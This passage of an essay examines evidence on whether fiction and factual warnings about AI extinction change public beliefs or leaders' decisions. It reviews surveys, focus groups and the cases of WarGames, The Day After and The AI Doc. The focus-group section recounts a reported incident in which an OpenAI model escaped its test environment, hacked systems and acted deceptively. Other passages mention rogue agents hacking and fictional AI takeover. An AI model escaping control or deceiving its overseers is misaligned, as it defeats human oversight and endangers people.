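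*Don't Look Up* would be an awkward choice for the satire because so many people have seen it. Appel and colleagues excluded students who already knew one of their films, but doing that here would exclude much of the natural audience. A new film or a recorded performance of *The Fire Raisers* would avoid most of the problem. Researchers could try a written version first, since film may have less of an advantage than it seems. *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026) compared formats for survey experiments and found that, contrary to the researchers' expectations, an AI-generated video was not the strongest.

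For AI and several other dangers, the questionnaire should ask separately how likely participants think a catastrophe is by a given date, how worried they are, how they rank the problem against others, and which policies they support. Offering them the chance to donate part of their payment to a campaign would measure action rather than intention. Participants should answer a few weeks before the film, straight after it, a week later to check for a sleeper effect, and again after three and six months.

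The number of participants needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Each group needs about 15.7 divided by the square of that effect, measured in standard deviations. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size between two groups at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. The last column of the table assumes that 40 percent of participants drop out before the final survey.

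| Effect to detect | People per group | Three groups | People to recruit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 175 | 525 | 875 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 1,179 | 1,965 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 4,710 | 7,850 |

An effect of 0.1 is the sensible target because it is close to the average that Rahmani and colleagues found for dramas in natural conditions. It is small but could matter politically. If 48 percent of people supported a pause in AI development, an effect of 0.1 would raise support to about 53 percent.

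If participants' answers from before the film had a correlation of 0.7 with their final answers, researchers could use them to remove about half of the random variation, and would need to recruit about 4,000 people instead of 7,850. Applying a stricter threshold because there are three pairs of groups to compare would raise this to about 5,300. That is a lot of people to persuade to watch a whole film and answer five questionnaires. Appel and colleagues said their sample was so small because it was difficult to recruit people for two sessions.

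An experiment with 5,300 people would still be too small to answer some questions. If a third of them were Republicans, it could reliably detect a backlash among Republicans only if the backlash were about 0.17 standard deviations or larger. Researchers might also want to tell half the viewers that the film could be about AI, to see whether this changes the film's effect. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the film's effects with and without that hint would take about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

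The experiment also would not show who would choose to watch each film. *Approaching Climate Change Through Fiction?* (2025) found that people who rarely avoid thinking about threats preferred non-fiction about climate change, while people who often avoid it had no preference. The documentary might therefore persuade more of the people assigned to it but have less of an advantage in attracting people who would rather not think about AI. Researchers could test this by adding a fourth group whose members choose their own film.

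## Tests of factual warnings about AI

Nobody seems to have tested the effect of a story about AI extinction, but several researchers and campaign groups have tested factual warnings. They gave people headlines, articles, videos or a public talk and asked about their beliefs straight afterwards. These studies are the best available guide to how easily such beliefs change. A factual warning can raise people's estimate of the danger within an hour, especially if they are new to the subject, but it is much less clear that the warning makes them want to act.

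### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest randomised test, three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The experiments tested the distraction hypothesis, that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Critics often made this charge in 2023. For example, *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

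Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to see five headlines about catastrophic risks, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about benefits, or none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and their opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

People who read about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing one than people who read nothing did. The difference was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 6 to 7 percent of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale, the difference was only 0.31 points and was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

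The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms. If the distraction hypothesis were right, these ratings should have fallen.

| Rating of present harms | First result | Repeat in June 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
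| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

Only the fall in the impact rating fits the hypothesis, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with more people. The results are good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction doesn't make people dismiss bias or job losses. But participants rated each risk separately and could raise both ratings, whereas a government dividing up a research budget can't increase every share. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, therefore treats the effect on funding and regulators' attention as an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

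The experiments are weaker evidence about belief in extinction than the headline result suggests. The capability question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem, so participants could give a higher answer because they had become surer that AI could cause a catastrophe, without thinking that it will. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this and added separate questions about likelihood and impact, but the effects they report for catastrophic risk are all for capability. The comparison group also read nothing, so some participants in the catastrophe group may have guessed what the researchers were interested in and answered accordingly.

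### One reading session

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, for example by saying that a model "thinks", affects readers' views. They gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, with or without such language, and found that it made little or no difference. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who worries that human-like machines in films mislead the public, although the wording of a text is a much weaker influence than an actor playing a robot.

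To check that a single session could change anybody's mind, Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet. It contained extracts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and large-scale harm from AI, including a claim that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. These readers came to see AI's effect on society less positively, and they became less confident that testing could make AI safe.

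The study reports its evidence as Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the results are if the reading changed people's answers than if it didn't. The factor was 147,324 for AI's effect on society and about 37 for safety testing. Both are strong evidence of a change, but they don't measure its size.

The statements closest to existential risk included one that humans might no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. The results were inconclusive on whether the packet changed how far participants agreed with these statements.

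Hou and colleagues assigned the reading packets at random, but they compared the Doomsday readers with their own earlier answers and not with the other groups, so this part of the study is a before-and-after survey. The questions about safety testing and loss of control also changed between the two surveys, in the same order for everyone, and people may have found the second set easier or harder to agree with. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times, so that result is the most trustworthy. It shows that a single session of alarming reading can make people more negative about AI, but not that it can persuade them that AI might escape control.

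### Early surveys of articles and videos

The oldest studies measured beliefs about extinction most directly. In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants the public to know more about existential risks, surveyed ten groups of 50 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Each group read one article or watched one video about the risk from AI. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Videos raised it more than articles.

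The Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items in April 2023. The largest increase, 11 percentage points, came from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Time article calling for an indefinite shutdown. Reporters had laughed when Peter Doocy read from the article at a White House press briefing, but it could still persuade people who read the whole argument.

A Fox News video about the White House's response raised the average estimate by about 8 points, but the median barely changed. A few viewers must have raised their estimates a great deal while most hardly changed theirs. Averages can hide this pattern. It matters for campaigners because an audience of fifty in which ten people are badly frightened and forty are unmoved is different from one in which all fifty are slightly more worried.

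Support for a pause in AI development also rose in the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium*. The share of respondents who said laboratories should pause training more powerful systems for at least six months increased from 24 to 39 percent. The share who wanted the government to impose a pause if the laboratories didn't do so increased from 22 to 35 percent.

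These figures probably exaggerate the effect. The surveys had no comparison group, and demand effects were likely because participants answered the same questions about extinction just before and just after the article or video. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and one commenter on the results pointed out that its American users are unusually liberal and well educated. The surveys are also dated, since the first took place only weeks after ChatGPT's release.

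### An evening at Harvard

A more recent before-and-after survey covered the audience at a Harvard University event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may be better at understanding what humans want because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

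*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 89 of roughly 180 attendees completed a survey before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a comparable loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 left it unchanged. The changes depended heavily on how much people said they already knew about the argument. The table leaves out one person who had known nothing about it.

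| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People at all levels of familiarity started with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not catching up with everyone else. The simplest explanation is that arguments most affect people who haven't heard them before. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may also have got more out of the counterarguments. That is possible, but only two experts changed their answers, which is far too few to explain anything.

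Part of the pattern may have arisen because Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just changed their minds might well have concluded that they hadn't known much about the subject before, while those who hadn't changed their minds might have felt that they already knew it.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book with an alarming title, and its average estimate beforehand was already about three times the 16.2 percent that AI researchers gave in 2023. The researchers, unlike the audience, weren't asked to assume that companies would carry on unimpeded. People who would never attend such a talk might resist it more, but they would also have more room to raise their estimates, so it is hard to say how a more typical audience would respond.

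The missing comparison group matters less here than in a survey with weeks between the two rounds, because outside news is unlikely to have changed people's minds during an hour in a lecture hall. But nobody knows how the same people would have answered after hearing a good speaker argue that AI is safe. Audience members may also have felt they should give higher answers after listening to Soares, as he and Kestin acknowledge. Anonymous polling should have reduced this demand effect but not eliminated it.

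Forty people completed only the first survey, and some may have left unimpressed. If none of the forty changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey was 4.4 points instead of 6.4. Respondents also answered in broad bands, which Kestin and Soares converted to midpoints, so a change from 59 to 61 percent would count as a rise of 20 points.

Soares had an interest in the result because he gave the talk and co-wrote the study. To their credit, he and Kestin list most of these weaknesses themselves and published the result among experts, which doesn't make the talk look good.

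If warnings most affect people new to the subject, they should have less effect as it becomes familiar. The share of participants who named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction was about 7 percent in the Existential Risk Observatory's first surveys and 12 percent in April 2023. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* puts awareness much higher in 2026. An earlier update, *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, describes the measure as rough and notes that some participants don't take the questions seriously. Still, an increase is believable after three years of news about AI.

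### Which warnings people say would move them

Campaigners usually care more about whether people will act than about their probability estimates. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which warnings about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to build public demand for regulation. They accept that AI could cause extinction, so they had no reason to make that danger look unimportant. But they argue for campaigning on other concerns and present the test as support.

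One survey tested 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children. Extinction ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

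Forced choices rank messages well because participants can't call every message excellent, but they don't measure how much any message would achieve. Participants had to pick one message from each set, so a message could win every comparison without getting anyone to sign anything. Three messages are also too few to represent a theme well. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for the whole mental health theme, and a clumsy sentence about extinction could have done the same for that theme.

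People may not know which messages would move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a climate study in which people said they would respond best to gentle and polite messages. When the researchers tried the messages on 350,000 people, urgent messages that told people what to do worked better.

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, used a stronger design, a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Its earlier Manifund funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, had described a "mobilization gap" between people's concern about AI and their willingness to act on it. A technology entrepreneur summarises the trial in the essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Participants read about various harms from AI and said how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harm scored highest,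 at 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

Extinction therefore came last in two countries and with two different methods, so its ranking is fairly convincing. The results were less consistent for jobs, which was the most compelling theme in America but ranked near the middle in Britain. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this may be because people in their focus groups cared deeply about losing work but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political matter.

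Despite the low score for extinction, more than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. The essay doesn't say how many of them had read about extinction. A message about one danger can also raise concern about another. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that in Social Change Lab's research, autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat, and that reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. Perhaps readers can picture how an armed machine would kill people but not how AI would cause extinction.

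### A real incident

Tests in the summer of 2026 suggest that people also want to know that something like it has already happened. The research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal Americans, who used dials to show their reactions as they listened to a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) names no sponsor and gives no sample size. It reads as advice to a campaign for regulation, because Engagious looks for the most "compelling narrative" in favour of safety rules and dismisses the optimistic script tested for comparison as a collection of weak arguments.

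In July, the script told participants to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

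The contrast between the two rounds could have other causes. Engagious made other changes to the script, such as replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising, and participants in the second round had been exposed to several more weeks of news about AI. Still, the result makes sense, because people who distrust technology executives have little reason to believe their predictions but don't need to trust them to believe that an event has already happened. The event also partly answers the objection that warnings about AI can never be tested, though one escape from a test environment is far less serious than a permanent loss of human control.

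### Believing without acting

A warning can raise belief without raising willingness to act, because the decision to act also depends on whether people think acting would help. Suppose an article raises someone's estimate of the chance of extinction from 10 percent to 20 percent. This doubles their reason to sign a petition they think might help, but they still have no reason to sign one they think can't.

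Support for regulation may also not depend on belief in existential risk. In the July focus groups, participants backed the six regulations that Engagious described, such as compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If a parent already wants a kill switch because of what chatbots do to children, persuading them that extinction is more likely would not change their view of the policy.

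The Observatory's results show that belief and policy support can rise together. But its participants had just read or watched something about the danger, and saying "yes" to a pause took them no effort. Signing a petition takes slightly more effort, and marching takes much more. PauseAI and another group, Pull the Plug, held a protest in London in February 2026 that drew about 300 people at its peak, according to Transformer. It was the largest AI protest Britain had seen. Many protesters talked about data centres, art or corporate power, so the crowd wasn't made up only of people worried about extinction.

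Emotion may matter too. In Social Change Lab's trial, people who felt angry were more willing to act, while people who felt anxious were not. This is a correlation, and people who already wanted to act may have been angrier to begin with. But if anger does make people more willing to act, that would help explain why messages about extinction do badly, since an accident nobody intends gives people more reason for fear than for anger.

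### Applying the results to films and plays

The Harvard result suggests that a film would most affect viewers who know little about AI risk, and a popular film can reach many more of them than a book talk. This advantage applies less to *Don't Look Up* and *The Fire Raisers*, because people who have never heard the argument about AI are the least likely to interpret a story about a comet or a pair of arsonists as being about AI.

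Fiction also can't have the effect that the Hugging Face story had in the focus groups, because its events didn't happen, but films may help people understand real events. When participants heard about the incident, they brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The script had prompted them by acknowledging that the danger sounded like Hollywood, but the comparison doesn't seem to have made them dismiss it. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that killer robots and charismatic heroes instead leave audiences thinking that an AI takeover is as fictional as superhero villains. Films may have both effects at different times, giving people a reason to laugh off the danger when there is no real case to point to, and a familiar picture of what went wrong after an incident.

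The effect sizes from these studies can't be applied directly to films. Participants read five headlines attentively because a researcher has asked them to, whereas a film has to hold its audience for two hours and may move people more if it succeeds. Viewers can also dismiss a comedy as only a joke, which is harder to do with a news report. None of the studies that measured belief followed up with participants weeks later, so they can't show whether the effect of an argument about AI fades as quickly as the effects of the climate films and stories did.

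Satire may have an advantage over a plain warning because it can give people someone to be angry with, and anger was associated with willingness to act in the British trial. *Don't Look Up* has a president and a billionaire as villains, while an article about badly specified goals has none. A trial could measure whether viewers would direct their anger at AI policy, or only at politicians they already disliked, by offering them a petition after the film.

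## Films and books said to have moved leaders

A film could affect AI policy without changing public opinion if it influenced the few people who set that policy. People who hope for this often cite Ronald Reagan, a former actor who watched films on Friday and Saturday nights at Camp David, the presidential retreat. No survey or experiment can test a claim about a film's effect on one particular leader. The only way to check such a claim is to trace the steps from the screening to the decision, look for a document or witness to support each step, and consider what else favored the same decision.

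### WarGames and computer security

In *WarGames*, released on 3 June 1983, a teenager hacks into a military computer, thinking it belongs to a games company, and nearly starts a nuclear war. One of its writers, Lawrence Lasker, had known the Reagans since childhood, when they came to his parents' dinner parties. He rang Nancy Reagan's office and arranged a screening. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, former assistant press secretary Mark Weinberg recalls watching the film with the Reagans at Camp David on 4 June. When it ended, Nancy Reagan asked whether that could really happen.

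*Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war by the journalist Fred Kaplan, recounts what happened next. The following Wednesday, Reagan described the plot to a White House meeting of officials and members of Congress, none of whom had seen the film. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it was possible. Vessey replied a week later, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think." Memos, working groups and studies followed, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a confidential directive on protecting the government's telecommunications and computers. Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) calls it the first White House policy directive on hacking.

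This is the best-supported of the stories about films and leaders. A witness remembers the screening, Reagan's question came directly from the plot, and the directive survives. The weak point is that the directive came 15 months after the question, and in that time other people had their own reasons to want one. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned the Pentagon about intruders for years before he advised the film's writers. American intelligence agencies were already exploiting similar weaknesses in Russia and China, according to FindLaw. In the summer of 1983, Milwaukee teenagers made national news by breaking into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and elsewhere.

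The specialists therefore learned nothing from *WarGames*. The film prompted Reagan to ask a question that the Pentagon could already answer, and someone then had to send him that answer. The film probably made the policy come sooner, but some kind of directive would very likely have come anyway.

The film did not determine the policy either. It mainly warned against letting machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, whereas the directive was about keeping intruders out of computers. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who drafted the directive, had worked at the National Security Agency and put his old agency in charge of computer security. Congressman Jack Brooks objected to giving a spy agency that role, and Congress passed his bill to take it away. Other members of Congress used the film more directly in 1984, when committees considering the first federal laws against hacking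 watched clips from it. One committee described it as a realistic picture of the threat. A president alarmed by a film about AI might similarly choose a remedy the film's makers would hate, such as a race to build superintelligence before China does.

### The Day After and arms control

The evidence that *The Day After* affected Reagan emotionally is stronger, because he recorded his reaction. He watched the film, which depicts a nuclear attack on Kansas, at Camp David on 10 October 1983, six weeks before the public could see it. In that day's diary entry, he called it "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed".

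The evidence that the film changed his policy is weak. In the same entry, he concluded that America must do all it could to have a deterrent and to prevent nuclear war, both of which he already believed. His entry for 18 November, two days before the broadcast, shows that the administration meant to present the film as a reason to carry on with what it was doing.

Craig (2023), in *‘The Day After’*, makes a more careful case for the film's influence. He argues that the film and other events of autumn 1983 led to a stark reversal in Reagan's language and policy towards the Soviet Union. In September, Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. In November, a NATO exercise called Able Archer alarmed the Soviet leadership, and on 18 November Reagan's defence secretary and General Vessey briefed him on the plans for nuclear war. Any of these other events could have frightened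 Reagan even if he had never seen the film.

Reagan did speak in a more conciliatory way in January 1984. But he did not sign the treaty abolishing a whole class of nuclear missiles until December 1987, with Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become Soviet leader only in 1985. Weinberg flatly denies that films shaped Reagan's policy on the Soviet Union or nuclear weapons, and says Reagan had formed his views long before. A loyal aide might be expected to say this, but the dates support him, since Reagan had called for making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" in March 1983. The film may have made Reagan feel more strongly about a goal he already had, but nobody can point to a decision he would have made differently without it.

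### Mission: Impossible and Biden's order on AI

Of these cases, only President Joe Biden's involves both a film about AI and a decision about AI. In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Biden watched the film at Camp David some time before 30 October 2023, when he signed an executive order setting safety rules for AI. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and told the Associated Press that if Biden wasn't already worried about AI, the film gave him "plenty more to worry about".

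The word "more" suggests that he was. Drezner's *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated* quotes at length from the Associated Press article, which lists many other influences. Biden's science advisers had devoted two meetings to AI, and his cabinet had discussed it at two more. He had questioned technology executives and campaigners, seen fake images of himself and his dog, and heard how software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. The work began before the film came out. In March 2023, when reporters laughed at the question about everyone dying, his press secretary was already describing a "comprehensive process".

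Drezner, a political scientist who teaches a course on popular culture and policy, then shows how the anecdote grew. *People* reported that Biden "felt more pressure" to create safeguards after watching the film, and the AV Club wrote that he "apparently started taking AI seriously" because of it. Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity "helped inspire" the order. According to Drezner, the articles whose headlines he collected added no information about the order to the original report. He suspects that the fakes affected Biden more than the film did, and that the film mostly affected Reed.

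So the film may have added slightly to Biden's concern, but there is no evidence that it changed anything in the order. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### The AI works of 2025 and 2026

Several recent works deal with AI existential risk directly. They range from invented stories to plain argument, and some mix the two.

| Work | Form | Reach | Officials known to have read or seen it |
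| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *AI 2027* (April 2025) | Forecast written as a story | Free online and widely discussed | Vice President JD Vance |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) | Argument, with a fictional scenario in the middle | Bestseller | Former officials who endorsed it, such as Ben Bernanke |
| *The AI Doc* (March 2026) | Documentary | About $1.27 million in cinemas, then streaming | None named |
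| *Doomers* (2025) | Play based on a real event | Small venues | None named |

Of these works, *AI 2027* has the best evidence that a leader read it. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, wrote it as a month-by-month history of the near future, in which AI takes over the work of AI research. It has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race on and the AI kills almost everyone. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he was worried about such scenarios and had read the paper. But when Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

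Vance's later conduct gives little sign that *AI 2027* changed his policy. Gokmen (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos throws White House AI strategy into ‘chaos’*, summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that he was "alarmed" in April 2026 after a White House briefing on AI's new abilities. He warned the heads of the main AI companies that models like Anthropic's Mythos, which could find software vulnerabilities on its own, might enable cyberattacks that local governments could not handle. The White House then began to consider formal oversight of the most advanced models. *AI 2027* may have prepared him to take the briefing seriously, but his alarm was about hacking by an existing model. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that by late September Vance was praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies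 instead of regulating them.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, is mainly an argument for an international ban on building superintelligence. Its middle part is a story about a fictional AI called Sable, which escapes its developers and destroys humanity. Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, and Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser on nuclear weapons, recommended the book. Their praise made it more respectable, but they had left government and had no official say in policy. The book also led to public talks, including one at Harvard where Soares and Greg Kestin surveyed the audience.

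Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on 23 September 2026 that would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development, create a federal department of AI and punish offenders with up to 20 years in prison. The ban and pause make the bill look like a result of the book, but Sanders credited it to the "most knowledgeable scientists in our country", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. The bill came weeks after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Other campaigners, including the people behind the *Statement on Superintelligence*, had also been calling for a ban. The book may have influenced the scientists or the campaigners, but nobody has documented such an indirect effect.

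Plays about AI have reached far fewer people. Matthew Gasda's *Doomers* is fiction based on the weekend in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and it played in small venues in New York and San Francisco. A theatre in San Francisco may well attract people who build AI, so a play there could influence them without reaching a politician. Ayad Akhtar's *McNeal* ran on Broadway in 2024 with the film star Robert Downey Jr., but it is about a novelist who uses a chatbot, not about extinction. Neither play has a known effect on policy.

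### The AI Doc and its critics

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* is the closest thing to a mass-market film about AI existential risk. Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, directed it with Charlie Tyrell. In the film Roher, who was about to become a father, asks experts what kind of world his son will live in. The team interviewed more than 40 people, according to WTOP News' *A group of Oscar winners set out to make the definitive AI* (2026). An early round of over 80 emails to people in the industry got six replies. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the Anthropic founders Dario and Daniela Amodei eventually took part, but Elon Musk agreed to an interview and never came.

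Few people saw *The AI Doc* in cinemas. It took $646,020 in 786 theatres on its opening weekend, according to The Numbers' page of the same name. At roughly $12 a ticket, that is fewer than 70 people per theatre over three days, and the full American run comes to a little over 100,000 tickets. Netflix added the film on 15 September. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group whose co-founder Tristan Harris appears in the film, wrote in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people could now see it. That is the number of people with access, and there is no public figure for how many have watched.

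Harris hoped that the film would do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* did for climate change, and his group wanted it to create "massive public pressure". He has also compared it to *The Day After*. On Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), he argued that the race between companies and countries will change once they fear a shared defeat more than losing to each other. This is a reasonable account of what would have to happen, but a film would have to frighten the rivals on every side, because if it frightened only one president, that president might just race harder.

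Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026) found that reviewers most often complained that the film was too deferential to the people it interviewed. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* describes a kind of whiplash as the film moves between people who expect utopia and people who expect the end of humanity. The reviewer wanted more from Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher who criticises the industry's politics and appears only briefly. Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* reports that an academic panel agreed after a screening that the film amplifies hype and anxiety, which help AI companies win investment and contracts. A member of a New York University teaching team wrote in *The AI Doc*, a collection of reactions, that the number of chief executives in the film made parts of it feel like a "sales pitch".

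Defenders reply that the film also includes moderate voices and lets viewers decide. ScreenAnarchy's *THE AI DOC* (2026) concedes that the film's refusal to take a side can seem frustrating, but argues that it reflects how uncertain the future of AI is. In remarks quoted in The News International's *Can AI be trusted?*, Roher himself called one executive "media-trained up the wazoo" and said that cynicism about AI was too easy. The executives' presence also has some value as evidence. Another member of the New York team was struck that, when pressed, they say they are "growing" their systems rather than fully programming them.

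I think the defenders have a good answer about extreme views but a poor one about company heads. Serious researchers do expect catastrophe, so leaving them out would misreport the debate, although a viewer can't tell from a series of interviews how many experts hold each view. But uncertainty about the future doesn't justify leaving an executive's claims unchallenged. The executives' sales pitch didn't persuade everyone, though. Metro Weekly's review, *The AI Doc Explores Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found the pessimists more realistic than the optimists because the optimists stood to profit.

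The Alliance for Secure AI's *Screening of THE AI DOC* advertised a premiere-night event in Washington, and an article in The National Interest (2026) used the film to argue that Congress must not stay passive. Neither names a politician who watched it. By contrast, Blumenthal and Kean's *A film about unidentified phenomena gets a congressional audience* describes a Capitol Hill screening of a UFO documentary attended by five members of Congress, two of whom it names. Their attendance alone would not show that the film influenced any decision.

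### What the cases can and cannot show

The well-documented case of *WarGames* shows how a film can influence a leader. It had an effect because a president watched it and asked a specific question of someone who could get an answer. Experts had already studied the problem, and officials knew what they wanted to do about it. This suggests that people who want a film to affect AI policy should have a credible briefing and a workable proposal ready for a politician who asks whether the film's events could really happen.

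The most convincing evidence that a film influenced a leader is something that could only have come from the film, such as Reagan's account of the plot to a room full of officials. General worry is much weaker evidence, since Biden could have got that from his advisers. Timing is weaker still. *The AI Doc* reached Netflix eight days before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill and two weeks before the White House announced its accord with the industry, so crediting the film with the bill because of the dates would mean crediting it with the accord too.

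In *What Are the Odds?*, published on the conservative site RedState, Becker (2026) found it suspicious that the documentary arrived on Netflix just as a senator filed a "kill switch" bill, although he notes in his headline that the film had taken three years to make. A simpler explanation is that AI was in the news. Rogue AI agents had hacked real systems and company heads were calling for caution, which would have encouraged politicians to propose laws and viewers to watch a film about AI.

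We can't tell from these cases how often films influence leaders. If the Reagans watched two films a weekend at Camp David on 20 weekends a year, they would have seen 320 over eight years. Only two of those, fewer than one in 100, regularly appear in stories about Reagan's policies, and only one has a convincing link to a decision. The 20 weekends are my assumption, but any plausible number gives a low rate. Reagan was also more likely than most leaders to be influenced by films, because he had been an actor and liked to retell plots.

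People remember the successes because nobody writes articles about films that had no effect on a president. The people who tell these stories also often have a reason to believe them. Screenwriters like to think they changed history, and campaigners need to persuade donors that films work. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work in Hollywood, found that many advise on films to win support for a cause. He calls the result the "WarGames effect", and told MEL Magazine that the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* helped people to stop giggling at the danger and led to public hearings. Campaigners would want the same for AI after the laughter at the White House, but they can't work out their chances from a list of successes.

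The count could also be too low. A minister might take an idea from a novel or film and forget where it came from, or prefer not to admit it. A better study would list officials and everything they are known to have watched or read about AI, then record whether or not each official's actions changed.

### Whether it could happen again

David Sirota doubts that a film could repeat what he thinks *WarGames* achieved. He told Shapira that the film scared many people at the top of government, and that Congress then passed laws, including the Computer Security Act, that began to address its central fear. He said people in the 1980s had more of a "collective consciousness", while in today's "noisy mediascape" they can't agree on basic facts or even on which problems are the biggest.

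Sirota's account simplifies the history a little. None of the officials at Reagan's meeting had seen the film, and according to Kaplan they were trying not to smirk. Brooks's Computer Security Act undid part of Reagan's directive. It dealt with the security of government computers, not the danger Sirota describes of letting a machine control nuclear launches.

He is right that no film about AI is likely to gather an audience as large as that of *The Day After*. But that audience did not produce a mass movement, and *WarGames* reached Reagan the day after it opened, through a family friend. Divided media are much less of an obstacle to reaching one official than to persuading the whole country at once, and may even help. Vance mentioned *AI 2027* as the work of somebody who had been on Douthat's podcast, a fairly specialised programme. Sirota, who follows politics for a living and worries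 about AI, told Shapira he hadn't read *AI 2027*.

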